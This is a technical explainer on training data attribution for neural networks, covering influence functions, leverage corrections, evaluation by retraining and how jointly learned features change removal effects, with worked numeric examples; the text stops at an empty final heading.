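# Attributing a neural network's outputs to training examples when features and readout are trained together

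## What it means to trace an output to training examples

Training data attribution traces a machine-learning model's output back to the examples it learned from. For example, if an image classifier labels a husky as a wolf, attribution tries to identify the training photographs responsible. This can be done exactly for a linear model fitted by least squares, because its output is a sum with one term per training example. A neural network also ends in a linear step, but it learns the inputs to that step from the same examples. Each example therefore affects the output through both the learned inputs and the fit of the linear step, and the exact sum covers only the second effect.

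The network has two parts. The first part, every layer except the last, turns an input x into a list of numbers h(x), called the representation. Each number is a feature. The last layer, called the readout, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products, so the network's output is f(x) = w · h(x). Joint training fits h and w together on the same examples, which is the normal way to train a network from scratch.

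The training loss measures how badly the model's outputs match the labels, summed over the training examples, often with a penalty on large parameters. Its gradient lists the slope of the loss in each parameter, and training takes many small steps down that slope, each using a small random batch of examples. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how fast each slope changes as the parameters change. It matters for attribution because removing an example removes its contribution to the gradient, and the curvature of the loss determines how far the parameters then shift. Retraining means running the whole procedure again on changed data.

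The simplest case has one feature, equal to 1 for every input, so the model always outputs the same number w. If the training labels are 4, 4 and 10 and the loss is half the sum of squared errors, the gradient is 3w − 18 and the Hessian is 3. The gradient is zero at w = 6, the average of the labels. Without the 10, the gradient is 2w − 8, so the retrained model outputs 4.

### Contribution, removal and similarity

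People who ask which examples are behind an output may mean quite different things, and even this model gives a different answer to each.

| Training label | Share of the sum | Shapley value | Change in output after removal | Feature similarity to any test input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.5 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.5 | +1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.33 | 5 | −2 | 1 |

A contribution is the share of an output that a sum assigns to one example. Here 6 = 4/3 + 4/3 + 10/3, so the contributions add up to the whole output. This suits someone who has to account for one decision in full, or to divide a payment among the suppliers of the data. But other rules divide the same total differently, so a contribution means little without the rule behind it. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, credits each example with the average change it makes to the output as examples join the training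 set in random order. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* notes that these scores also sum to the total. If the output is 0 before any example has joined, the Shapley value assigns 5 to the example labeled 10 and 0.5 to each example labeled 4.

The removal effect is the change in the output from retraining the model without an example or group of examples. Deleting an example with label 4 raises the output from 6 to 7, even though that example has a positive share in the original output. This can happen because the share measures distance from zero, while the output after deletion is the average of the remaining labels, which is 7.

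Anyone who wants to repair a model needs the removal effect. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) describes a user who traces an error to wrongly labelled examples, or to training data from the wrong domain, and then corrects the data. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) lists behaviours that researchers have traced to training data, including memorised private records, vulnerabilities planted by a few poisoned examples, and shortcuts that rely on brittle signals. In such cases the user must decide what to delete or relabel, and an example's share of a sum does not predict the effect of doing so. AI safety researchers are also interested in these methods. *Training Data Attribution*, a report from June 2024, put their potential value for technical safety work in a similar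 category to that of support for mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings.

Similarity depends only on the representation. Two inputs with nearly equal features get nearly equal outputs, because the readout receives only the features. If the training images nearest to the misclassified husky are all wolves on snow, the background is an obvious possible cause of the error. But similarity does not depend on labels. In the averaging model it is 1 for all three examples, though one of them raises the output and the other two lower it. Similarity takes little compute to calculate, and *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu et al., 2025) describes methods that use it as a filter, estimating removal effects only for the test input's nearest neighbours. This filter discards influential examples that lie far from the test input.

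Sign conventions differ between papers. In this report, a contribution is positive if it raises the output, and a removal effect is the output without the example minus the output with it. Chen and colleagues use the same order of subtraction, while Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, subtract the output without the example from the output with it. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, measure effects on the test loss, so a positive score means the example is harmful.

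The influence function is the derivative of the trained model's output with respect to the weight of one example in the training loss. Deleting the example changes its weight from 1 to 0, so the negative of the influence function estimates the effect of removal. The influence function is +4/3 for the label 10 and −2/3 for each 4, which gives estimated removal effects of −4/3 and +2/3. The true effects are −2 and +1. The estimates have the right signs but are a third too small, because a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change in weight and deletion is a large change.

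### One run or the average over runs

The averaging model has a single minimum, and retraining always ends there. A neural network starts from random parameters and takes its batches in random order, so two runs on the same data give different models. Asking what would happen without a training example can therefore mean asking what one particular run would produce if it were repeated with the same starting parameters and batch order but without the example, or what the average output would be over many new runs on the reduced data.

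Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, make the difference precise. Let f̂ be the predicted output after some change to the data, f the output of an actual run on the changed data, and E the average over training randomness. The expected squared error of the prediction splits in two:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

The mean squared error of a predicted output is the squared difference between the prediction and the mean output over training runs, plus the variance between runs on the same data. A better attribution method can reduce only the first term. Suppose that four runs without some example give outputs of 1, 3, 3 and 5. A prediction of 3, their mean, has a mean squared error of 2, all of it from the variance. A prediction of 4 has a mean squared error of 3, of which 1 is reducible. Fixing every random choice in training makes the variance zero, and Ilyas and Engstrom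 do this when they differentiate through a whole run.

An engineer investigating a deployed model usually wants to know how training examples affected that particular model. Someone choosing data for a model that does not exist yet would naturally want the average effect over training runs with different random seeds. Perfect predictions for individual runs would also give the average, since one could take their mean over many seeds, but perfect predictions of the average would not give the result of each run. Confusion about such distinctions is common. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026), which concerns systems whose behaviour affects the data they receive later, attributes most disagreement in that literature to different counterfactuals rather than to the quality of the estimators.

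The average change in output can also miss part of an example's effect. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one example moved the mean output most, while removing a different example most changed the distribution of outputs. Removing the second example shifted the mean only modestly but sharply increased the spread between runs. They also used their method to find handwritten digits with a large effect on the variance and a small effect on the mean, and retraining confirmed the predictions. An engineer who wants training to give repeatable results would care about those examples, but a score based on the average change would rank them low.

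### Testing an attribution by retraining

A predicted removal effect can be checked by retraining without the removed examples, whereas no experiment can show that 4/3 is the correct share of 6. The standard tests therefore grade attribution methods by how well they predict the results of retraining, including methods whose scores were originally defined as shares of a sum or as similarities.

The most direct check is to delete one example, retrain, and compare the resulting change with the predicted one. This is called leave-one-out retraining, and checking a whole training set this way takes one retraining per example. The effects are also small. Nguyen and colleagues trained a two-layer convolutional network on 500 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, with and without each image. Using the last five checkpoints of ten runs, they tested whether each training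 image's effect on each test image differed from zero. A p-value near zero means that chance alone would rarely produce such an effect. The average p-value was 0.69 when the starting parameters varied between runs and 0.49 when only the batch order did. On 150 handwritten digits from three classes, the averages were 0.33 and 0.025 respectively, so removing one example can have a detectable effect when the data are simple and the starting parameters are fixed. Every experiment had some pairs with a stable effect, but they were rare, and Nguyen and colleagues advise trusting attributions only for those pairs. The problem is probably worse in larger datasets, where a single example usually contributes less to the loss.

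Deleting many examples at once gives a bigger signal. In a deletion test, one removes the top-ranked examples for a test input, retrains the model, and records how far the output falls. A variant looks for the smallest set whose removal flips a classification, but because the search follows the attribution scores, the set it finds may be larger than necessary. Deng and colleagues point out that such searches assume the effects of single examples add up, which isn't always true. In the averaging model, deleting one 4 raises the output by 1, but deleting both 4s raises it by 4. Near-duplicates in real data can hide each other's effects in the same way. A deletion test also doesn't check the ranking of examples below the cutoff.

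The most common measure today is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), from *TRAK* (2023), which holds that an attribution is useful insofar as it predicts what training on a given subset would produce. To compute the LDS, one draws random subsets of the training data, all of the same size. The prediction for each subset is the sum of its examples' attribution scores. One then trains on each subset, usually several times with different seeds, and averages the outputs. The LDS is the rank correlation between predictions and averaged outputs across subsets, averaged over test inputs. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) notes that this takes M × R training runs for M subsets and R seeds. The LDS therefore measures how well the attribution scores predict the average output over runs.

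Take four training examples a, b, c and d with scores 3, 1, −1 and 2, and four subsets of two.

| Subset | Summed score | Predicted rank | Output after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 4 | 4 | 0.9 | 4 |
| b, d | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| a, c | 2 | 2 | 0.7 | 3 |
| c, d | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |

The ranks differ by 1 in two rows, so the squared differences sum to 2. For m subsets without ties, the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (that sum) / (m(m² − 1)), which here is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Multiplying all the scores by ten would not change this correlation, so a high LDS is not evidence that a method gets the size of an effect right. A correlation of 0.8 is also unimpressive with four subsets, because four of the 24 possible orderings score at least that high, and a random ranking would therefore do so one time in six.

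Averaging over many test inputs reduces that chance variation but leaves a bias. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) corrects this bias with a classical formula. If predictions and outputs are jointly Gaussian and the true score is 0.48, the score measured with four subsets will average 0.39. On CIFAR-10, corrected scores from 32 subsets were as accurate as uncorrected scores from 96.

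Two LDS scores are comparable only if the subsets are of similar size. Vary and colleagues retrain on half the data, whereas Ilyas and Engstrom remove between 1 and 20 percent, which stays closer to the full dataset and so favours methods that extrapolate linearly from it. Because the prediction is always a sum of individual scores, LDS doesn't measure how well a method captures the way examples act together. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes this objection, arguing that quite different patterns of joint effects can have identical individual scores, and that models that directly predict the output of a whole subset preserve more of these joint effects.

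Training randomness lowers the LDS of even a perfect attribution. If λ is the variance between runs on one subset divided by the variance of the average output between subsets, then with R runs per subset the measured linear correlation is the true one divided by √(1 + λ/R). Vary and colleagues estimated a median λ of 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, 0.39 for the language model GPT-2 on WikiText-2 (text from Wikipedia), and 0.19 for the language model BERT on QNLI, a task of matching questions to sentences that answer them. With these values, a method that predicted the average output perfectly would reach a correlation of only 0.48 on CIFAR-10 with one run per subset, and 0.77 with five. On QNLI it would reach 0.98 with five. The image classifier started from random parameters and both language models from pretrained ones, which may explain much of the gap. A mediocre LDS for a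 network trained from scratch can therefore result as much from noise in the retrained models as from faults in the attribution.

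## The exact case: a linear readout on fixed features

Suppose the features are fixed before training, either chosen by hand or taken from a pretrained network with every layer but the last frozen. Training then fits only the readout weights w. With squared error and a penalty on large weights, this is ridge regression. Exact formulas give each training example's contribution to a prediction and, without retraining, the effect of deleting an example.

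### Every prediction is a sum over examples

Write h_i for the features of training example i, y_i for its label and r_i = y_i − w · h_i for its residual, the part of the label that the model fails to fit. The loss is

½ Σ r_i² + ½ λ|w|²

where λ now stands for the strength of the penalty. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so the pull of the examples on the weights exactly balances the pull of the penalty towards zero:

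λw = Σ r_i h_i, and therefore w = Σ (r_i / λ) h_i

Statisticians call this the dual form. The weights are a sum of the training examples' features, each multiplied by its residual over the penalty. Taking the dot product with the features of a test input x gives

f(x) = Σ (r_i / λ) (h_i · h(x))

Each term is one example's contribution. It is large when the example is similar to the test input and the model fits its label badly, and zero when the model fits the label perfectly.

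The argument extends from squared error to a general convex loss. *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (Sun and Valaee, 2026) starts from the same zero-gradient condition, with the negative of the loss's derivative with respect to the output replacing the residual. A representer theorem for neural networks uses the same identity. The dual form has one unknown per example instead of one per weight, so it can save computation when the weights greatly outnumber the examples.

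A minimal example has two training points, (x = 1, y = 3) and (x = 2, y = 3), with x itself as the only feature and a penalty of 1. The gradient with respect to the slope w is 6w − 9, which is zero at w = 1.5. The model predicts 1.5 at the first point and 3 at the second, so the residuals are 1.5 and 0. At the test input x = 1, the first point contributes 1.5 × 1 × 1 = 1.5 and the second contributes 0 × 2 × 1 = 0.

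Ridge weights are linear in the labels, so one can also split the same output exactly by how much each label adds to it. The shares of 4/3 and 10/3 in the averaging model came from this kind of split. (That model has no penalty, so the dual form would divide by zero.) Splitting the output of 1.5 by label gives 0.5 to the first point and 1.0 to the second. The second point therefore accounts for two thirds of the prediction under this split and none of it under the dual form. The split by label fails for most other losses because the weights are no longer linear in the labels.

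### From influence to the exact removal effect

To get the influence function, give example i a weight a in the loss and differentiate the zero-gradient condition at a = 1:

dw/da = H⁻¹ h_i r_i

where H is the Hessian, Σ h_j h_jᵀ + λI. The influence on the output at x is therefore r_i (h(x) · H⁻¹h_i). In the two-point data H = 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. At x = 1 the first point has an influence of 1.5/6 = 0.25, so the estimated removal effect is −0.25. Refitting without that point gives a slope of 6/5 = 1.2, and the true effect is −0.30.

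The estimate is too small because deleting the point also lowers the Hessian, from 6 to 5, and the influence function still divides by 6. With many features, deletion subtracts h_i h_iᵀ from H. A standard identity for the inverse of such a matrix, the Sherman–Morrison formula, gives the exact answer:

removal effect = −r_i (h(x) · H⁻¹h_i) / (1 − s_i), with s_i = h_i · H⁻¹h_i

The number s_i is the example's leverage, which is how much the model's prediction for that example changes per unit change in its label. Raising the first label from 3 to 4 would raise the prediction at x = 1 by 1/6, so its leverage is 1/6. Dividing −0.25 by 1 − 1/6 = 5/6 gives −0.30. The correction replaces the residual of 1.5 with the one the point would have if the model were trained without it, which is 3 − 1.2 = 1.8. In the averaging model every leverage is 1/3, so the influence estimates there were a third too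 small.

| At test input x = 1 | First point | Second point | Both points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, dual form | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Share, split by label | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Leverage | 1/6 | 2/3 | – |
| Influence estimate of removal | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| True removal effect | −0.30 | 0 | −1.50 |

As in the averaging model, an example's contribution doesn't equal the effect of removing it. The first point contributes the whole output of 1.5, but deleting it lowers the output by only a fifth, because the second point then has a residual of 0.6 and contributes 1.2. The change in output is therefore −1.5 + 1.2 = −0.3. Sun and Valaee's derivation splits the change in the weights in the same way, into the terms lost with the deleted examples and the adjustments to the remaining examples' terms. A contribution describes one particular fit, with every other residual held fixed, but the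 residuals change when the data change.

The removal effect also depends on what stays fixed during retraining. Sun and Valaee average the loss over the examples, so the total penalty shrinks with the data set. With that convention, the slope after deletion would be 1.33, and the removal effect would be −0.17 instead of −0.30.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, trace the leverage formula to statistics papers of the 1970s and point out that machine-learning researchers have often treated influence functions as accurate for linear models despite this formula. Ignoring leverage can change the ranking of examples as well as the size of the estimates. An example with an influence estimate of −0.40 and a leverage of 0.1 has a true effect of −0.44, while one with an estimate of −0.30 and a leverage of 0.5 has a true effect of −0.60. Hu and colleagues prove that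 this kind of reversal can make influence functions miss the most influential example in a linear regression. The examples most likely to be missed are outliers, which tend to have high leverage and are often what the user is looking for.

### Deleting groups

The leverage correction doesn't make removal effects additive. In the two-point data, the corrected effects add up to −0.30, but deleting both points leaves only the penalty, so the slope becomes 0 and the output falls by 1.5. The contributions do add up to 1.5, the full drop from deleting both points.

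There is an exact formula for groups too. It needs the cross-leverage of each pair of deleted examples, h_i · H⁻¹h_j, which measures how strongly the label of one pulls the prediction at the other. For a group S,

removal effect = −Σ (h(x) · H⁻¹h_i) u_i, where u solves (I − M)u = r

with both the sum and the residuals r running over S. The matrix M has the leverages on its diagonal and the cross-leverages elsewhere. An influence function replaces M with zero, while adding up the corrected single effects keeps the diagonal and drops the rest. In the two-point data the cross-leverage is 1/3, and solving the two equations gives u = (3, 3) and a removal effect of −(1 × 3 + 2 × 3)/6 = −1.5.

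Hu and colleagues describe two ways in which the simple sum goes wrong. One is amplification, which occurs, for example, when the data contain identical copies of an example. If there are c copies and each has leverage s, deleting all of them has c(1 − s)/(1 − cs) times the effect of deleting one. For four copies with leverage 0.2, this is 16 times the effect, whereas the simple sum predicts four times. The other is cancellation, where two examples each raise the output when deleted alone, but deleting both raises it less than deleting one of them. A search for the most influential group can partly allow for these interactions by recomputing the scores after each deletion, though this takes more computation. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, recomputing also helped with classification and nonlinear networks.

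### Logistic regression

Classifiers usually have a different loss. In logistic regression with two classes, the readout's output w · h(x) is a score, and the model turns it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)) for the positive class. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Its derivative with respect to the score is p − y, where y is 1 or 0, so the dual form still holds exactly:

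w = Σ ((y_i − p_i) / λ) h_i

Removal is harder because each example now adds p_i(1 − p_i) h_i h_iᵀ to the Hessian, so the curvature depends on the weights and changes as they move. No finite formula of the kind above gives the retrained weights. The natural substitute is a Newton step, which computes the Hessian of the remaining examples at the old weights, then jumps to the point where the loss would be smallest if that curvature were constant. This is exact for squared error, where the curvature is constant, but approximate for logistic regression. When one example is deleted, the step amounts to dividing the influence estimate by 1 − s_i, as before, with leverage s_i = p_i(1 − p_i)(h_i · H⁻¹h_i).

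Suppose the training set has two points, x = 1 and x = 2, both with the positive label, and the penalty is 1. The trained weight is 0.715. Deleting the second point changes the score at x = 1 by −0.314. The influence estimate is −0.209, a third too small in magnitude, and the corrected estimate is −0.316. Deleting the first point changes the score at x = 1 by −0.194. The influence estimate is −0.178, and the corrected estimate is −0.202. The correction makes both estimates more accurate, but leaves them slightly too large in magnitude.

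Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, ran the first large test of such estimates for groups. On each of five data sets, including spam emails and handwritten digits, they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25 and 25 percent of the training examples. They filled many of the groups with related examples, such as ones that clustered together or that all had a large influence on the same test point, because deleting similar examples should make the approximation least accurate. They retrained the model without each group. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, although the estimates were usually too small, sometimes by a lot. A single Newton step was much more accurate on most of the data sets where they tried it.

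Their theory couldn't explain why the rankings were so good. They constructed artificial data on which the influence function and the Newton step disagreed even about the sign of the effect, but left open why the two agreed more closely on real data.

### Rescaled influence functions

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) offers a better estimator. A Newton step needs a new inverse Hessian for every group, and its estimates for single examples don't add up to its estimate for the group. The rescaled influence function takes the Newton step for each example separately and adds the results. In logistic regression, this means computing the ordinary influence once, dividing each example's value by 1 − s_i, and summing over the group. This adds little computation, since the leverages s_i come from the same inverse Hessian. Because the scores are additive, sorting the examples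 still gives a candidate for the most influential group.

The tests used readouts over fixed features. A frozen pretrained network supplied the features for the image, sound and film-review tasks, and the features for the emails were word counts.

| Task | Features | Training examples | Features per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural or artificial sounds (ESC-50) | 512 | 1,600 | 0.32 |
| Cats or dogs (CIFAR-10) | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
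| Trucks or cars (CIFAR-10) | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
| Dogs or fish (ImageNet) | 2,048 | 1,800 | 1.14 |
| Spam or genuine email (Enron) | 3,294 | 4,137 | 0.80 |
| Positive or negative film reviews (IMDB) | 512 | 40,000 | 0.01 |

The last column matters because the leverages in a linear model with no penalty and no redundant features add up to the number of features, so their average is the number of features per example. A penalty lowers this average. With 0.01 features per example, the correction hardly matters for a typical example. As the ratio approaches 1, a weakly penalised model can have an average leverage high enough for influence functions to miss most of the effect.

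On the first five tasks, Rubinstein and Hopkins deleted groups of between 0.1 and 5 percent of the training examples. Some groups were random, some were clusters of similar examples, and some came from the examples with the largest influence on test losses or predictions. After each deletion they refitted the readout to convergence and measured the change in test predictions, test loss and loss on the original training set. The rescaled estimates were close to the actual changes in nearly every case and agreed with the full Newton step, while the ordinary influence estimates were typically too small. Rubinstein and Hopkins also varied the number of film reviews. The rescaled and ordinary estimates agreed when there were many more reviews than features, but the ordinary estimates got worse much faster as the sample shrank. On the dog and fish images, ordinary influence functions became accurate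 only under a strong penalty.

These results also explain most of what Koh and colleagues saw. If all examples have roughly the same leverage, ordinary influence estimates are too small by roughly the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. If leverage differs a lot between groups, the ranking can change. On the cat and dog images, the factor varied so much with how the groups were chosen that a larger influence estimate did not reliably mean a larger effect, but the rescaled estimates stayed accurate.

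Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) independently reached the same correction in *Newfluence*. They prove that when the numbers of features and examples grow in proportion, the ordinary influence estimate is the true effect multiplied by 1 − s_i, up to a smaller error. In a simulated logistic regression with 500 examples, 1,000 features and a weak penalty, the leverages they report average about 0.69, so the ordinary estimates would recover only about a third of a typical effect. These estimates still ranked the examples well, with a Kendall's τ (a rank correlation) of 0.88, compared with 1.00 after the correction. With a penalty a thousand times stronger, the average leverage fell to about 0.05 and both methods ranked the examples perfectly. Skipping the correction may therefore matter little for identifying the most important examples, but estimates of how far a prediction will move could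 be off by a factor of three.

A poisoning test shows why the underestimate matters in practice. Rubinstein and Hopkins took a test image of a truck or a car, gave it the wrong label and added it to the training set, as an attacker might to flip the model's answer on that image. They then estimated how much the image's score would change if the planted copy were deleted. Ordinary influence functions underestimated the effect, and the rescaled version came much closer. An attacker could exploit this underestimate to hide a harmful example from a defender who screens data by influence. But Rubinstein and Hopkins don't expect their method to be a secure defence against poisoning in general.

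The rescaled version can be inaccurate for large groups because it accounts for each deleted example's effect on the curvature separately, not for their combined effect. Deleting a fifth of the data at random, for example, removes about a fifth of the curvature. In an averaging model with 100 examples, the influence estimate for deleting 20 is 20 percent too small, and the rescaled estimate is still 19 percent too small because each example's leverage is only 0.01. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) adds a second rescaling, which multiplies the summed estimate by n/(n − k) when k of n examples are deleted. That factor is 100/80 here, and it brings the estimate within about 1 percent of the truth.

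The same work shows how the errors grow for logistic regression on random Gaussian features, with n training examples, d features and k examples deleted at random. The error of the Newton step grows as kd/n², ignoring logarithmic factors. The gap between the Newton step and the ordinary influence function is larger by a factor of roughly √(d/k) + √(k/d), which is about 10 with 400 features and 4 deleted examples. The proof assumes that d and k are both far below √n. The simulation, with 65,536 examples and 512 features, falls outside that range, but the Newton step and the doubly rescaled estimate were still clearly the most accurate. They were also the most accurate on film reviews with frozen features.

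All these experiments refit only the readout, so their accuracy is limited evidence about a whole network. The dog and fish images come from ImageNet, which was also used to train the network that supplied their features. Some of the deleted images may therefore have helped shape those features, but neither the retrained models nor the estimates include that effect.

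## What changes when the features are learned from the same examples

In a jointly trained network, the readout's gradient is still zero at the end of training, so the output is an exact sum of the training examples' contributions through the readout. But that sum is computed with the final features held fixed, so it doesn't include the examples' effect on the features themselves.

### Two routes from an example to an output

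Let q be the weight of one training example in the loss. The output is f(x) = w · h(x), and both w and h(x) depend on q, so the chain rule gives

df(x)/dq = (dw/dq) · h(x) + w · (dh(x)/dq)

The first term, the readout route, is the change in the output caused by changes in the readout weights. The second term, the feature route, is the change caused by changes in the test input's features. For example, adding a photograph of a wolf on snow to the training set can increase the readout weight on an existing feature that responds to white backgrounds, and can also make that feature respond more strongly to snow.

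The two routes are not independent, because the best readout weights depend on the features. When the features change, the readout adjusts, and that adjustment is part of dw/dq. Refitting the readout on frozen features omits this adjustment, so it does not measure the readout route of a jointly trained network.

The feature route is small if the features barely move during training. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) varied this movement with a scale factor that sets how fast the inner layers learn relative to the readout. Test accuracy rose during training whether the features moved a little ("lazy" learning) or a lot ("rich" learning), so good accuracy is not evidence that the feature route is negligible. For language models, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) found in *First is Not Really Better Than Last* that gradients from the middle attention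 layers estimate influence better than those from the first or last layers. This suggests that the last layer alone misses part of an example's influence.

### A network with two parameters

The smallest network with both routes is f(x) = abx, where b is the feature weight and a is the readout weight. The feature is h(x) = bx. Take the same two training points as before, (1, 3) and (2, 3), and the loss

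½(3 − ab)² + ½(3 − 2ab)² + ½(a² + b²)

The predictions depend only on the product p = ab, which is the slope. Many pairs (a, b) give the same slope, and the penalty is smallest when a and b have equal magnitude, where it equals |p|. For positive p, the derivative of the loss is then 5p − 9 + 1, which is zero at p = 1.6. Both weights are √1.6, or about 1.265. (Their negatives give the same slope.)

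With a single weight, the slope was 1.5. The data are the same, but the penalty on the slope has changed from ½p² to |p|. The lasso, a kind of regression that can set a coefficient to exactly zero, also uses the second form.

Without point 1, the derivative is 4p − 6 + 1 and the slope becomes 1.25. Without point 2, it is p − 3 + 1 and the slope becomes 2. If b stays at its trained value and only a changes, the problem is ridge regression on the feature bx, and the slope is

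b²Σxy / (b²Σx² + 1), with b² = 1.6

This is 9.6/7.4 = 1.297 without point 1 and 4.8/2.6 = 1.846 without point 2.

| Change in output at x = 1 | Delete point 1 | Delete point 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain a and b | −0.35 | +0.40 |
| Refit a only | −0.303 | +0.246 |

Refitting the readout gets both signs right, but it underestimates one effect by 14 percent and the other by 38 percent.

The chain rule shows where the difference comes from. Differentiating the zero-gradient conditions for a and b with respect to the weight q of one point gives two equations:

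9 (da/dq) + 7 (db/dq) = r b x

7 (da/dq) + 9 (db/dq) = r a x

Here x is the point's input and r is its residual, which is 1.4 for point 1 and −0.2 for point 2. The 9s and 7s are the entries of the Hessian. The 7s couple the equations, because the best value of each weight depends on the other. For point 1 both right-hand sides are 1.77, so da/dq and db/dq are both 1.77/16 = 0.111.

| Influence on the output at x = 1 | Point 1 | Point 2 |
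|---|---|---|
| Readout response with b fixed | +0.249 | −0.071 |
| Readout adjustment to the change in b | −0.109 | +0.031 |
| Feature route | +0.140 | −0.040 |
| Total | +0.280 | −0.080 |

The first two rows add up to the readout route, which is +0.140 for point 1, equal to the feature route. The frozen-feature answer of +0.249 is closer to the total than to the readout route because a moves much further with b fixed than in joint training, which makes up for most of the missing feature route.

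For a full deletion, the change in the product ab also includes a term for both weights changing at once. Deleting point 1 lowers each weight from 1.265 to 1.118. Each route lowers the output by 0.186, and the joint term adds back 0.022, for a total change of −0.35.

### A feature that vanishes

Freezing the feature gave an answer of the right sign and roughly the right size in that example, but it can also fail completely. Suppose the training set is three copies of the point (1, 3), and the penalty is 7 times ½(a² + b²). With n copies and a positive slope p, the derivative of the loss with respect to p is np − 3n + 7. For three copies, it is zero at p = 2/3. For two copies, it is 2p + 1, which is positive for every positive p, so the loss is lowest at p = 0 and deleting one of the three copies removes the feature altogether.

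| Copies left | Slope after retraining a and b | Slope after refitting a only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.261 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The refit predicts 0.48 because b still has the value fitted to all three copies. If b is then refitted to the new a, the slope falls to 0.27, and refitting a again lowers it to 0.17. A weaker feature leads to a smaller readout weight, which weakens the feature further. When both weights are near zero, each refit sets one to about Σxy/7 times the other. This factor is 9/7 with three copies, so the weights grow, but 6/7 with two, so they shrink to zero.

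Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022), in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, prove the general version for linear networks with one hidden layer and a single output. The best weights are all zero if and only if the association between inputs and labels is no stronger than the penalty. In the one-input network, this means that |Σxy| is at most the penalty. By contrast, the slope of a single-layer ridge regression shrinks as the penalty grows but reaches zero only if Σxy is zero. Ziyin and colleagues saw a similar contrast on CIFAR-10, where strong enough weight decay (a penalty on squared weights) reduced ResNet-18 to the accuracy of a trivial model, while a linear regressor never fell that far. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) cites a matching theorem for a simplified model in which the features are free parameters. In that model, the best features and readout are both zero if weight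 decay exceeds the size of the target covariance.

The example depends on keeping the total penalty fixed. If the loss is averaged over the examples, as in Sun and Valaee, deleting one of three identical points changes nothing. Deleting a point can still eliminate the feature if the feature is rare. If we add seven examples with x = 0, average the loss over all ten, and set the penalty to 0.7, the slope is again 0.667. Deleting one copy of (1, 3) then lowers the average of xy from 0.9 to 0.667, which is below the penalty, so the slope drops to zero.

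Large models also have thresholds for rare data. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), which mixed synthetic biographies with web text, reports that a language model learns a fact only if the fact's frequency in the training data exceeds a threshold, which follows a power law in the size of the model. This threshold comes from limited model capacity, whereas the one in the two-parameter network comes from the penalty. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) cites an effect that Varma and colleagues named "ungrokking", in which a network no longer generalises once its training set falls below a critical size. If a model is just above such a threshold, deleting a few examples could remove a whole ability, and a method that freezes the features would miss this.

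The vanishing feature also makes removal effects non-additive. Deleting any one copy lowers the output by 0.667, and so does deleting two, so adding the two single effects overestimates the joint effect, giving 1.333, twice the original output. With ten copies and the same penalty, adding single effects underestimates the joint effect. The slope is 2.3, and deleting one copy lowers it by only 0.078 because the other nine are enough to sustain the feature. Eight such effects add up to 0.62, but deleting eight copies leaves two, too few to sustain the feature, so the slope falls by the full 2.3.

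### Several minima

The two-parameter network has two minima, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. They give the same output, so it doesn't matter which one training finds. With a third weight, different minima can give different outputs. Ziyin and colleagues prove that a linear network with two or more hidden layers and weight decay always has a local minimum where every weight is zero. For f(x) = abcx trained on copies of (1, 3) with equal penalties, any other minimum has a slope above 0.75. A run that starts close to zero ends at zero, while a run that starts further away may learn the feature from the same data. The effect of deleting a copy therefore depends on where retraining starts.

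In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) use "warm-start gap" for the difference between retraining from the original random start and retraining from the trained weights (a warm start). Influence functions describe the neighbourhood of the trained weights, so they are conceptually closer to a warm start. On handwritten digits, the rank correlation between influence estimates and actual changes in test loss was 0.01 for a small fully connected network retrained from the original start and 0.35 for a warm start. But for VGG13, a deeper convolutional network, the correlations were −0.07 from the original start and −0.51 from a warm start. Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random examples per network, too few to conclude much from correlations of this size.

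We can ignore this obstacle only if we assume that the loss has a single minimum, or that deletion moves the network to a nearby minimum and retraining starts from the old one. Otherwise, we have to average over many runs, which takes a lot of compute. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs across 50 random seeds to measure the effects of deleting just 50 examples one at a time. Within each seed, the runs with and without an example had the same starting weights and batch order, which removes much of the noise from the comparison.

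### Rescaling symmetries

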